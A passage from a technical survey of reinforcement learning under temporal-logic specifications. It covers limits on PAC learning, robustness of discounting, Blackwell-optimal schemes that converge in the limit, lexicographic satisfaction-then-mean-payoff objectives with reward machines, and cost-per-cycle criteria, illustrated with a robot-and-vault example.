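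For the two-discount scheme with Q-learning, this probability rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. At lower values of p, more samples were needed to reach the same probability. Results were similar for the other methods and for a second task on a grid adapted from Sadigh and colleagues. In that task, the agent often got stuck in place and some cells were traps.

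Yang and colleagues say that the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate grows exponentially, but the lower bound they prove grows only in proportion to 1/p. Growth proportional to 1/p also looks exponential when each value of p is a fixed fraction of the last, so the experiment does not show that the problem is harder than the bound implies.

The researchers had adjusted some learning settings so that every method would converge within 100,000 steps, which they could do because they knew p. A designer who does not know p cannot tell which curve a new environment will follow, and so cannot tell how far along it the learner is.

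### A leak too slow to notice

Alur and colleagues proved a similar result for safety at about the same time. Suppose a robot must always stay safe, and it can either stay in room A or move permanently to room B. In one building, room A is safe forever, but room B floods with probability d at each step. In another building, the rooms are reversed. A robot that stays in the wrong room is certain to fail eventually, and no policy is nearly optimal in both buildings.

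Their definition of PAC learning suits an algorithm that runs forever and returns a policy after every step. It limits how many times in total the algorithm returns a policy more than ε below the best. Suppose the algorithm must stay within a limit of 1,000, with probability at least 0.9, in every environment with these states and actions. Each of the first 2,001 policies is bad in at least one of the two buildings, so at least 1,001 of them are bad in the same building. But with d = 0.00005, the learner has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no flood during these steps, and without a flood it cannot know which building it is in. It therefore cannot stay within the limit with probability 0.9 in both. The same argument rules out any other limit if d is small enough.

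Alur and colleagues note that the proof also works for reachability, with some changes. It extends to average reward too, because with a machine that gives a reward of 1 per step until the first violation, the average reward equals the probability of staying safe. A PAC algorithm for average reward would therefore also be a PAC algorithm for safety. The theorem of Yang and colleagues is stronger in one respect, because it covers every specification without a fixed horizon, while Alur and colleagues show only that some specifications in each class are not learnable.

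### Small changes and large jumps

Alur and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a lack of robustness, a term they apply to both criteria and translations. A criterion is robust if, for every environment and every ε, a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate estimate of the environment is within ε of optimal in the environment itself.

Satisfaction probability fails this test. In an example adapted from theirs, a robot is in a room that is safe forever, and a door leads to certain disaster. Staying put satisfies G safe with probability 1. Suppose the robot estimates that the room has a 0.0001 probability per step of becoming unsafe, and that the door has a 0.0001 probability of leading to permanent safety. Under this estimate, staying is certain to fail eventually, so the robot takes the door and fails, although staying would have succeeded. A cautious learner might make such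 an estimate by giving every event it has not seen a small probability. Shrinking the errors does not change the robot's choice as long as they remain positive.

Under discounting, the same error is harmless. With a reward of 1 per safe step and γ = 0.99, staying is worth 99 per cent of the maximum according to the estimate, and the door is worth 0.01 per cent.

Changing the environment as well as the rewards does not remove the problem. The goal-state scheme of Hahn and colleagues changes the environment by adding a state to the product. Alur and colleagues prove that no such conversion from safety to discounted rewards can be robust if each step in the new environment uses at most one step of the old one. If it were robust, a small error in the original probabilities would cause only a small loss under the discounted reward, and hence only a small loss in satisfaction probability. But in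 the room with the door, such an error can cause a total loss in satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a conversion could be robust if one new step may use any number of old ones, but simulating such an environment might take unboundedly long.

### The effective horizon

Discounted return is robust because an agent with discount factor γ in effect looks only about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Multiply the return by 1 − γ, so that with rewards between 0 and 1 the score also lies between 0 and 1. Now suppose that two copies of a robot follow the same policy in two slightly different environments, with the same random numbers, and that at each step they have a probability of at most d of diverging. If they diverge at step t, the scores of their runs can differ by at most γ^t, because everything before that step is identical. The expected difference is therefore at most

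d · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = d / (1 − γ)

A policy's value differs between the two environments by at most the per-step error d times the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). With d = 0.00001 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.001. A policy that is optimal in one environment is at most twice this far from optimal in the other.

The buildings with the two buttons show why this makes discounted return learnable. If each step that ends in the vault earns a reward of 1, the right button has a discounted score of p/(1 − γ(1 − p)). The wrong button scores 0 under every criterion.

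| p | Chance of an open hatch in 1,000 presses | Discounted score of the right button (γ = 0.99) | Average reward of the right button | Its probability of F vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.503 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 0.091 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 0.0099 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1.0% | 0.0010 | 1 | 1 |

If the designer accepts an error of 0.01 in the discounted score, the learner can ignore any p below about 0.0001, because even the wrong button then scores within 0.01 of the best. For any larger p, about 30,000 presses open a hatch with probability 95 per cent, so that many presses are enough for every p. At γ = 0.9999, the effective horizon is 100 times as long, and the number of presses needed rises to about 3 million.

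Under average reward, the right button is worth 1 for every positive p, so no p is small enough to ignore. Average reward has no effective horizon, and an event that happens once in a million steps can determine the whole score. It therefore has the same difficulty as satisfaction probability. The optimality-preserving translation to average reward depends on this sensitivity to rare events, since it could not be exact if the criterion ignored them.

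Discounted LTL avoids the theorem by changing the specification. Yang and colleagues also conjecture that the reward schemes with discount thresholds are PAC-learnable for any fixed discount factors. Such a guarantee would apply to the scheme's own score, not to the satisfaction probability.

### Raising the discount factor round by round

A learner can still succeed in the limit. Alur and colleagues had left open whether any algorithm does so for all of LTL. Le and colleagues showed that one does in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, giving an algorithm for average reward that uses their reward machine with memory.

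Their proof uses Blackwell optimal policies, which have the highest discounted return at every γ from some value γ* up to 1. A finite environment always has a memoryless one, because it has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies and the return of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ, so the ranking of the policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. Since the return multiplied by 1 − γ tends to the average reward as γ approaches 1, a Blackwell optimal policy also has the highest average reward. In the example with the icy ramp and the corridor of 11 steps, taking the corridor is Blackwell optimal, with γ* about 0.950.

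Nobody knows γ* in advance, so the algorithm keeps raising γ. In round k, it calls a PAC algorithm for discounted return with

- discount factor γ = 1 − 1/k,
- error ε = 1/k,
- failure probability δ = 1/k².

Round 10 uses γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01. Round 1,000 uses γ = 0.999, an error of 0.001 and a failure probability of one in a million. Each round takes finite time because the discounted problem is PAC-learnable. A practical version could reuse the samples from earlier rounds.

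With probability 1, every policy from some round on has the highest average reward. The proof has three steps:

1. The expected number of failed rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. Since this is finite, the number of failed rounds is finite with probability 1, so there is a last one.
2. Let Δ be the gap between the best average reward of any deterministic memoryless policy and the next best. Once γ is close enough to 1, the return of every such policy, multiplied by 1 − γ, is within Δ/4 of its average reward.
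3. Once the permitted error is also at most Δ/4, a successful round returns a policy whose average reward is at most 3Δ/4 below the best. Every suboptimal policy is at least Δ below the best, so the returned policy is optimal.

The failure probability must be 1/k² rather than, say, 1/k, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite and so would not show that the failures ever stop.

Suppose the robot's only options are the corridor and a ramp that succeeds with probability 0.6. If the corridor takes 11 steps, the algorithm selects it in every successful round from round 21 onwards. If the corridor takes 1,001 steps, the algorithm does so only from round 1,959 onwards. It may have recommended the ramp in nearly all earlier rounds, so a long series of identical answers is weak evidence that the answer is right.

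### No signal that the search is over

No rule can reliably detect, in every environment, when the current policy is optimal. Suppose a rule always stops eventually and declares the current policy optimal, and is right with probability at least 0.9. Suppose also that in a building where both rooms are safe forever, it almost always stops within a million steps. If one of the rooms instead floods with probability one in a billion per step, the robot has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing no flood in a million steps, so the rule still almost always stops by then. The policy it declares optimal is wrong for at least one choice of the flooding room, so for one of these choices the rule is wrong nearly half the time or more, which contradicts the assumption that it is right with probability at least 0.9.

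Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, determine when an algorithm that identifies optimal policies can stop in finite time. For all their criteria, from average reward through bias optimality to Blackwell optimality, the environment must have a unique Bellman optimal policy. This roughly means that only one policy always chooses an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. The building with two safe rooms fails this condition because it has a tie. Boone and Tuynman also give a stopping rule that triggers in finite time whenever this is possible. Until it triggers, however, the designer cannot tell whether it needs more data or will never trigger.

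### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, find optimal policies in the limit without using rewards. They consider the probability of reaching a set of target states, which is the core of the problem for every ω-regular specification once the agent has the product. A PAC algorithm exists for this task if the learner knows the smallest non-zero transition probability, p_min. Their learner does not know p_min, so stage k of their method guesses that it is 1/2^k and uses the same value for the permitted error and the failure probability.

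In each stage, the algorithm simulates the environment and counts transitions. It subtracts a safety margin from each observed frequency to get a cautious estimate of the probability. With 1,000 tries and an error tolerance of 0.01, the margin is about 0.05, so an observed frequency of 0.90 becomes 0.85. The algorithm then calculates a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target from each state by treating the unassigned probability as failure, and an upper bound by treating it as success.

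The upper bound can stay at 1 in end components outside the target, just as the inescapable pit could keep a value of 1 when γ was 1. The algorithm therefore merges each maximal end component into a single state and uses only the actions that leave it.

If p_min is 0.00001, the guess is low enough from stage 17 onwards. If the best policy beats the next best by 0.001, the permitted error is small enough from stage 10. Every stage from 17 onwards then returns an optimal policy unless it fails. Only finitely many stages fail, because the failure probabilities have a finite sum. The number 17 appears only in the analysis, since the algorithm is not given p_min or the gap between the policies.

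The earlier theorem of Le and colleagues gives a finite round after which every policy their algorithm produces is optimal, so Palasamudram and colleagues understate it when they describe that algorithm as converging only in value. The newer algorithm's threshold is an improvement because it depends on quantities that describe the environment directly, not on a discount factor. Palasamudram and colleagues report that optimal policies emerged quickly on standard benchmarks, but recognising that a policy is optimal requires already knowing the right answer.

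Le and colleagues discuss an older proposal by Brafman and Tennenholtz to guess ever larger mixing times, which measure how long a policy takes to approach its long-run average. This works for a fixed error ε, but it is unclear whether it leads to exactly optimal policies, because the mixing time grows as ε shrinks and the guesses may never reach it. The smallest transition probability does not depend on ε, so guesses that keep halving must eventually fall below it.

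### What a finite guarantee costs

A designer who can supply the missing information in advance gets a finite guarantee. The table illustrates several quantities used in the literature for this purpose, taking the two-button building with p = 0.00001 as the example.

| What the designer must know | Meaning | Value for the right button |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum transition probability | A lower limit on every non-zero probability | 0.00001 |
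| Expected distance | The average number of steps to the goal | 100,000 steps |
| Return mixing time, for an error of 0.1 | The steps after which the mean reward stays within 0.1 of its long-run value | About 1 million steps |
| Recurrence time, for an error of 0.1 | Roughly, the steps within which 90 per cent of runs settle and visit every state that will recur | About 230,000 steps |

If the learner knows the minimum probability of any possible outcome, it can conclude after enough tries that an outcome it has never seen is impossible. If that minimum is 0.01, 688 tries of an action in a state are enough to see any particular outcome with probability 99.9 per cent. If it is 0.00001, about 691,000 tries are needed for each action in each state. A designer who is unsure of the minimum can declare a lower value, but each tenfold reduction requires about ten times as many samples. If the declared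 value is too high, the guarantee no longer holds, and the data may not show this.

A known mixing time lets the learner judge a policy by its first T steps, but the learner then undervalues slower policies. If the designer declares a mixing time of 1,000 steps, the learner expects to see the benefit of a button within 1,000 presses, which rules out the building in question. The designer also needs to know the mixing times of the policies worth considering before the learner has found those policies. A known recurrence time helps in a similar way, because the learner can infer from a run of that length which states will keep recurring. Like the mixing time, it depends on the transition probabilities, and it is long whenever a run settles slowly.

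Knowing which transitions are possible reveals the right button in the original two buildings without any samples, but it is not always enough. Suppose both buttons can open both hatches, and when a hatch opens, one button leads to the vault nine times in ten and the other once in ten. The possible transitions are then the same in both buildings, and the learner again has to wait for hatches to open. An algorithm by Fu and Topcu (2014) therefore relies on a known mixing time as well as the known transitions.

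Another option is to give the learner no extra information about the environment and accept a weaker guarantee. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) that runs for a given time and returns a policy with a bound on its error. In the worst case the bound is 1, which gives no information about the policy, but the designer at least learns that the time was too short.

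*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) claims the first near-optimal sample bounds for its class of objectives, assuming the learner can sample any action in any state. Yang and colleagues' theorem also covers such learners, so a finite bound for GF goals must still depend on some property of the environment beyond its numbers of states and actions.

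## Satisfy the specification first, then maximise mean payoff

A designer may want the robot to visit the vault infinitely often and also to do as much ordinary work as possible. A lexicographic objective gives priority to the visits. Among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability, it selects those with the highest average of a separate, external reward. Kazemi and colleagues (2026) use a two-state environment to show that such an objective may have no optimal policy with finite memory.

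Applied to the robot, their example works as follows. The door between the dock and the vault never sticks. The robot earns 1 for each step that it stays at the dock, earns nothing otherwise, and must satisfy GF vault. If it stays at the dock for k steps, goes to the vault and comes straight back, then

Average reward = k / (k + 2)

With k = 198, the average is 0.99. To get within ε of 1, the robot needs k to be at least 2/ε − 2.

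The robot can also lengthen its stay by one step each round, staying for 1 step, then 2, then 3, and so on. After n rounds it has spent n(n + 1)/2 steps staying and 2n steps travelling, so its mean reward is (n + 1)/(n + 5). This is 0.962 after 100 rounds and 0.996 after 1,000, and it tends to 1. The robot therefore satisfies GF vault and has the same average reward as a robot that never leaves the dock.

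### Why finite memory falls short

Under a finite-memory policy, the robot's location and memory have only finitely many combinations. The run settles into a set of combinations that keep recurring, and each of these takes up a positive share of all steps. If the robot satisfies GF vault with probability 1, at least one of these combinations is at the vault. If the robot spends a share f of its steps there, the average reward is at most 1 − f, which is below 1.

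For a deterministic policy whose memory can take m values, the best average is (m − 1)/(m + 1). In each round, the robot can go through at most m memory values while at the dock, and it must leave on the last one. An average of 0.99 therefore requires 199 memory values.

Random choices can replace the counter. If a memoryless robot leaves the dock with probability q at each step, its average reward is (1 − q)/(1 + q), or 0.99 at q = 0.005. But the average is below 1 for every positive q, and at q = 0 the robot never visits the vault.

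### An obligation that costs nothing on average

The robot loses two steps of reward on each visit. GF vault sets no limit on the gaps between visits, so the robot can make the gaps longer and longer, and the average loss per step tends to 0. The same holds in any accepting end component, because a trip to an accepting step has a bounded expected length. An "infinitely often" goal therefore does not lower the best average reward available inside the component.

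This is correct for GF vault, but it may not be what the designer wants. If the stays double in length, the 26th lasts about 34 million steps, or more than a year at one step per second. A designer who needs regular inspections has to specify a maximum gap. "Visit the vault at least once in every 100 steps" is a safety specification, and the robot can satisfy it with an average reward of 0.98 by counting to 100.

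### Why a weighted bonus fails

A simpler idea is to add a bonus w to the external reward for each accepting step and maximise the average of the sum. In the two-place building, every step that ends at the vault is accepting, so the three obvious policies have the following averages.

| Bonus w | Stay at the dock | Visit the vault after every 198 steps | Stay at the vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9925 | 0.5 |
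| 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.04 | 10 |

If w is below 1, staying at the dock is optimal, and the robot never satisfies GF vault. If w is above 1, staying at the vault is optimal, which satisfies GF vault but earns no external reward. At w = 1 the two are tied. The patrol is never optimal, although it satisfies the specification and earns 99 per cent of the best external average. The policy with ever longer stays has an average of 1 at every w, because its bonuses become too rare to affect it. This policy ties with never visiting the vault for w up to 1, and is worse than staying at the vault for larger w.

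The designer could instead pay the bonus only when the robot arrives from the dock. A round with k steps at the dock then has average

(k + w) / (k + 2) = 1 + (w − 2) / (k + 2)

If w is above 2, the best choice is k = 0, and the robot shuttles without working. If w is below 2, longer stays are always better, and never leaving is optimal. At w = 2, all choices are equally good, including never leaving. The bonus fixes how much work a visit is worth, whereas the lexicographic objective requires infinitely many visits but does not reward more frequent ones.

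Combining the external reward with Le and colleagues' reward machine does not help either. In this building, that machine rewards either staying at the vault or shuttling constantly, and both earn an external reward of 0.

### A bit that calls for a visit

Kazemi and colleagues solve the problem with a reward machine that occasionally requires the agent to take an accepting step. It extends their method for a single objective, so it needs a communicating environment and an absolute liveness specification. The machine combines the automaton with one extra bit, which starts at 0:

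- While the bit is 0, the agent receives the external reward. At each step, the bit changes to 1 with probability β.
- While the bit is 1, the agent receives the external reward plus a negative amount c₁. This makes every such step worth less than the lowest external reward. The bit returns to 0 when the agent takes an accepting step.
- The agent can reset the automaton to its starting state, or reset the bit to 0. Either reset costs a large penalty, given by a negative reward c₂.

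The resets keep the product communicating. Without the second reset, an agent that could not reach an accepting step would never get the bit back to 0.

In the two-place building, with β = 0.05, c₁ = −2 and c₂ = −100, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Average from the machine | Average external reward | Probability of GF vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock and leave the bit at 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
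| Stay at the dock and reset the bit each time | −3.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay at the vault | −0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Work at the dock and visit the vault when the bit is 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

The last policy is the best. It averages one trip per 19 steps of work, so its external average is 19/21. The robot needs no counter, because the random bit determines when it leaves. Extra visits bring no extra reward, which avoids the problem with the weighted bonus.

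The reset penalty has to be large enough. If c₂ were above −3 in this example, the robot would do better to reset the bit each time than to visit the vault.

### How close the learned policy comes

Kazemi and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 there is a threshold β* such that, if 0 < β < β* and the reset penalty is sufficiently large, any positional policy on the product that maximises the machine's average reward also maximises the satisfaction probability and has an average external reward within ε of the lexicographic optimum. Such a policy needs only finite memory in the environment.

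As in the single-objective method, the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, so the proof considers two cases. If the probability is 0, the penalties do not change which policy has the highest external reward, and the agent maximises that reward alone. If the probability is 1, consider a policy that answers every call with an accepting step. Let v be the external average of its behaviour while the bit is 0, and let f be a bound on the expected time it needs to answer a call and resume its work. Then

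(1 − β) · v + β · c₁ · f ≤ average from the machine ≤ v

As β tends to 0, the machine's average tends to v. There are finitely many positional policies, so for small enough β, a policy with the best v has a higher machine average than every policy with a lower v. The machine only subtracts from the external reward, so the external average is at least as high as the machine's.

The threshold β* depends on how long the trips take. Suppose the robot can earn 0.9 per step in a near workshop or 1 per step in a far one. An inspection trip takes 2 steps from the near workshop and 50 from the far one, and the accepting step comes at the end of the trip. With c₁ = −2 and β = 0.001, the machine's average is 0.894 for the near workshop and 0.857 for the far one, so the agent chooses the near one. The far workshop allows the higher external average, but it has the higher machine average only if β is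 below about 0.0007. A designer who does not know the transition probabilities cannot calculate this threshold.

The penalty c₂ has a similar problem. The proof gives an explicit sufficient bound of −59 for β = 0.05, c₁ = −2 and a highest external reward of 1, but it assumes that an agent that keeps resetting does so about as often as the bit changes. In the earlier example with the lamp and the boiler, suppose that the lamp goes out on one step in 1,000, tending it earns an external reward of 1 per step, and the boiler circuit earns nothing. A robot that tends the lamp then needs a reset only about once in 1,000 steps. At c₂ = −60, these resets reduce its mean payoff by only about 0.06 per step, so the robot tends the lamp and violates the specification with certainty. A large enough penalty still exists, but it depends on the transition probabilities, as in the single-objective method.

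### Calls that become rarer

To reach the optimum exactly, Kazemi and colleagues take the learned policy and replace β with a sequence β(i), which gives the probability of a call at step i and tends to 0. The average reward lost to the visits then also tends to 0, so the average external reward tends to the optimum. This policy needs unbounded memory because it must store the current value of β(i).

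Their theorem requires only that β(i) tends to 0, but this is not enough for GF vault. If β(i) = 2^(−i), the expected number of calls is at most 1, and the robot has about a 29 per cent chance of never receiving one. With probability 1 it receives only finitely many calls and so violates GF vault, although its average external reward is 1. The sum of the β(i) must also be infinite. With β(i) = 1/(i + 1), the calls never stop, but the robot receives only about 13 in the first million steps. With 1/√(i + 1), it receives about 2,000. The average reward is 1 in both cases, so the designer can choose the more frequent inspections without reducing it.

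### Seven test cases

Kazemi and colleagues tested the construction with Differential Q-learning on seven small environments, without resetting them during training. The learned policies satisfied the specification with probability 1 in all seven. The times and rewards below are averages over five runs, and "infmem" is the two-state example.

| Test case | States in the environment | States in the product | Training time (seconds) | Average external reward | Stated optimum |
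|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infmem | 2 | 8 | 0.758 | 0.999 | 1 |
| vessels | 24 | 576 | 1.115 | −0.100 | 0 |
| grid4x4c4 | 16 | 512 | 1.959 | 0.004 | 0 |
| grid4x4c2 | 16 | 256 | 1.930 | 0.002 | 0 |
| grid5x5c4 | 25 | 800 | 1.977 | −0.001 | 0 |
| grid5x5c2 | 25 | 400 | 1.872 | −0.001 | 0 |
| grid4x7 | 28 | 896 | 1.741 | 0.000 | 0 |

The results show that the method can work without environment resets, but some of the rewards are hard to interpret. The default setting was β = 0.05, which should give an external average of about 0.9 in the two-state example. An average of 0.999 would need a β of about 0.0005, or a β that shrinks after training, and Kazemi and colleagues do not explain the difference. Two of the grid results are also slightly above the stated optimum, possibly because they were measured over a finite run or because the optimum was rounded.

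The researchers tuned all learning parameters by hand and did not compare the method with any other. The largest product had 896 states, so the experiments provide little evidence about larger problems.

### Planning with known probabilities

Research on combining the two objectives began with planning, where the algorithm knows the whole model. This research usually expresses the specification as a parity condition. Each state has a whole-number priority, and a run satisfies the condition if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For GF vault, the vault can have priority 0 and the dock priority 1. With a suitable automaton, parity conditions can express every ω-regular specification.

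In a mean-payoff parity game, an opponent makes the choices that chance makes in a Markov decision process. A winning strategy must satisfy the parity condition and keep the average reward at or above a threshold ν on every run, whatever the opponent does. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński studied these games in 2005. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) report in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* that deciding who wins is in NP ∩ coNP, so either answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, although finding the answer may take much longer. A winning strategy may need infinite memory even without an opponent.

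Chatterjee and Doyen show that the problem is easier when chance replaces the opponent. Their algorithm decides in polynomial time whether some policy satisfies both conditions with probability 1, whereas the previous best bound was polynomial space. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each even priority, find the largest end components in which it is the smallest priority.
2. Calculate the best average reward within each of these components, and keep those where it is at least ν.
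3. Calculate the highest probability of reaching one of the components that remain.

The second step can ignore the parity condition because of a lemma that generalises the two-state example. If the smallest priority in an end component is even and the best average reward there is at least ν, then some policy satisfies the parity condition and achieves an average reward of at least ν, both with probability 1. This policy combines one that achieves the best average reward with one that heads for a state with the smallest priority.

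The memory a policy needs depends on whether the threshold is strict. A policy may need infinite memory to achieve an average of at least ν, as the robot does at ν = 1, but finite memory is enough for an average above ν. In the two-place building, for example, the robot can exceed an average of 0.99 by staying at the dock for 199 steps in each round.

Unlike the lexicographic objective, this one treats the two conditions as equally necessary. Suppose one route always leads to a component that satisfies the specification and has an average reward of 0.5. Another leads with probability 0.9 to a component with an average reward of 1, and otherwise into a pit. At ν = 0.8, only the second route can satisfy both conditions, so the algorithm chooses it. Under the lexicographic objective, the first route is better because it satisfies the specification with probability 1.

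The two objectives can differ even when the specification holds with certainty. If chance sends the robot to a component with an average payoff of 0.2 or to one with an average of 1, each with probability 0.5, the value of the lexicographic objective is the expected average, 0.6. But the highest threshold the robot can meet with probability 1 is 0.2.

### When the total matters

Chatterjee and Doyen also study energy objectives, in which positive rewards charge a battery, negative rewards drain it, and its level must never fall below zero. In the two-place building, suppose staying at the dock leaves the battery unchanged and each step of a trip uses 1 unit. A robot that waits longer and longer between trips has a long-run average consumption of 0 per step, because the number of steps grows faster than the total consumption. But every trip still uses 2 units, so a battery with 2,000 units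 is empty after 1,000 trips.

If the robot can recharge, it may be able to continue forever with finite memory. Chatterjee and Doyen prove that memory of size 2·|Q|·W is enough for energy parity objectives, where |Q| is the number of states and W is the largest gain or loss in a single step. But the decision problem is harder than the one for mean payoff. They show that it is in NP ∩ coNP and at least as hard as solving parity games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

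### Learning without risking the specification

In *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018) study an agent that must learn the transition probabilities and rewards. They assume the agent knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. They remove all states from which the agent cannot satisfy the specification with the required certainty.

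Their guarantees depend on whether the specification must hold with probability 1 or on every possible run. The table gives the results for an environment that is a single end component, for any chosen error ε and failure probability δ. The optimum is the highest expected average reward among policies that meet the specification with the required certainty.

| Smallest priority | Specification holds | Memory | Average reward |
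|---|---|---|---|
| Even | With probability 1 | Infinite | Optimal with probability 1 |
| Even | With probability 1 | Finite | Within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Even | On every run | Infinite | Optimal with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Odd | With probability 1 | Finite | Within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Odd | On every run | Infinite | Within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ |

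The infinite-memory policy in the first row alternates between exploring at random and following the best policy under its current estimates. The exploration periods grow so that the estimates keep improving, but the periods spent following the best policy grow fast enough that exploration has a negligible effect on the mean payoff. Each exploration period lasts at least as many steps as there are states, so it has some fixed chance of visiting a state with the smallest priority. Continuing to explore is therefore enough for the agent to visit such states infinitely often and satisfy the specification.

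The finite-memory policy in the second row learns only once. It then alternates between a long period of work and a short period of random exploration. If its estimates are wrong, its mean payoff may be too low, but the exploration still ensures that it satisfies the specification with probability 1. This suits the lexicographic order, because learning errors affect only the second objective.

Satisfying the specification on every run is a stricter requirement. A door that sticks with probability 0.1 could stick forever, although this has probability 0. Suppose the robot can also reach the vault by a slow ladder that never fails. It can use the door but switch permanently to the ladder after 6 jams in a row on its first trip, 7 on its second, and so on. Every run then satisfies GF vault, and the probability that the robot ever switches is about one in a million. Křetínský and colleagues use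 the same idea in the general case and prove that the small risk of a lower reward is sometimes unavoidable.

If the smallest priority is odd, exploration can conflict with the specification. Suppose the robot may use the corridor between two wings only finitely often. It can compare the wings for a limited time, but must eventually stay in one. It may choose the wrong one however much memory it has, so infinite memory does not improve the guarantee when the specification must hold with probability 1.

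In an environment with several separate end components, the guarantee applies only within the component where the run ends up. Křetínský and colleagues leave open how the agent should choose which component to enter. Their theorem therefore does not solve the full lexicographic problem when an early choice permanently limits the reward.

The worst-case sample size is also exponential in the number of states, because random exploration may rarely reach some of them. If one of four actions leads forward in each of 24 successive states and the others lead back to the start, a random explorer gets through on about one attempt in 280 trillion. With 25 states, a minimum probability of 0.1 and an allowed loss of 0.1, the proof also requires each estimated probability to be within 0.000017 of the true value. A standard statistical bound then requires more than 6 billion tries of each action in each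 state, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

Kazemi and colleagues' claim that their article is the first to consider lexicographic ω-regular objectives with average reward is too broad. When the best satisfaction probability is 1, the 2018 paper already solves essentially the same problem within a single end component. The newer method's advantage is that the agent does not need to know the possible transitions or build a model of the environment, but it converges only in the limit, and the designer has to choose β and the penalties.

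### Safety first, then reward

"Always" goals are easier to combine with average reward if the agent knows which transitions are possible and can stay safe with certainty. Křetínský and colleagues describe a two-stage approach from earlier work. The first stage removes every action that could lead to a violation or to a state where the agent can no longer guarantee safety. The second uses an ordinary learning algorithm to maximise the reward with the remaining actions. The agent doesn't need to visit particular states occasionally to show that it is safe, and a memoryless policy on the remaining product is enough to achieve the best average reward.

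They warn against treating other goals in the same way. For example, replacing GF vault with a limit on the gap between visits gives a safety specification but can rule out policies with much higher rewards.

If safety cannot be certain, a plant may overheat, after which every later action has the same satisfaction probability. The lexicographic order then favours maximum production, even if the plant overheats again at every step. A designer who wants to limit further damage must account for it in the external reward or add another objective.

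Under this order, no gain in average reward can make up for a lower satisfaction probability, however small the difference in probability. A policy with a satisfaction probability of 0.951 and an average reward of 0.1 also ranks above one with a probability of 0.95 and an average reward of 1. Such close choices do not arise for absolute liveness specifications in communicating environments. In other cases, a designer may prefer to fix an acceptable probability, such as 0.95, and maximise the average reward among the policies that reach it.

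## Cost per cycle and reward under a required satisfaction probability

Under mean payoff, a robot with unbounded memory can visit the vault less and less often without lowering its average reward. This is a poor result for a designer who wants the robot to patrol forever at low cost. Two alternative planning formulations assume known transition probabilities. One divides the robot's costs by the number of completed visits, so every delay raises the cost per visit. The other maximises discounted reward among policies that reach a required satisfaction probability, which reintroduces the incentive to delay in another form.

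### Counting visits instead of steps

Ding and Smith (2014), in *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, consider specifications of the form GF π ∧ ψ. Here π is a recurring goal that the designer singles out, such as uploading data, and ψ is any other LTL formula. Each visit to π ends a cycle. Among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability, they look for the one with the lowest

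Cost per cycle = lim sup, as N → ∞, of E[ (g(0) + g(1) + … + g(N)) / C(N), given that the run satisfies the specification ]

where g(t) is the cost of step t and C(N) is the number of cycles completed by step N, plus 1. The limit superior is the highest level to which the ratio keeps returning, which is the cautious choice for a cost. The expectation leaves out failed runs because a run that stops visiting π but keeps paying has an infinite cost per cycle.

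The ordinary average cost per step divides the same total by N. Suppose the robot can patrol by a long route that takes 10 steps and costs 20, or by a short route that takes 4 steps and costs 12. It can also wait at a cost of 1 per step.

| Policy | Cost per step | Cost per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 2 | 20 |
| Short route | 3 | 12 |
| Short route, then a wait of 10 steps | 1.57 | 22 |
| Short route, then a wait of 1,000 steps | 1.01 | 1,012 |
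| Wait forever | 1 | infinite |

The two criteria rank the routes in opposite orders. Cost per step favours the long route because that route spreads its cost over more steps, and it favours waiting for the same reason. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the work, notes that a policy with the lowest cost per step may have an infinite cost per cycle, as waiting forever does here.

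If every step costs 1, the cost per cycle is the mean gap between visits. The robot whose waits double then has an infinite cost per cycle, although it satisfies GF vault with certainty. But a low mean still allows an occasional long gap. A robot with 99 gaps of 2 steps followed by one of 1,000 has a mean gap of 11.98, slightly lower than that of a robot that returns every 12 steps.

The criterion also requires waiting to have a positive cost. If waiting cost nothing, the robot could lengthen its waits indefinitely without raising the cost per cycle. Ding and Smith's definition allows costs of 0, but their proofs assume positive costs.

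Finally, the designer has to define a cycle so that completing it requires some work. In the two-place building, a robot that stays at the vault completes a cycle at every step. If the robot is meant to carry data from the dock to the vault, ψ has to require a trip to the dock between uploads.

### A credit for each completed cycle

The equations for the best policy show why delay no longer pays. Let λ be the lowest average cost, and let h(s) be the relative cost of starting in state s. For cost per step, the equation is

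h(s) = the minimum over actions a of [ g(s, a) − λ + E h(s′) ]

so every step earns a credit of λ, whatever the robot does. For cost per cycle, Ding and Smith's equation can be rearranged into

h(s) = the minimum over actions a of [ g(s, a) − λ · Pr(the step completes a cycle) + E h(s′) ]

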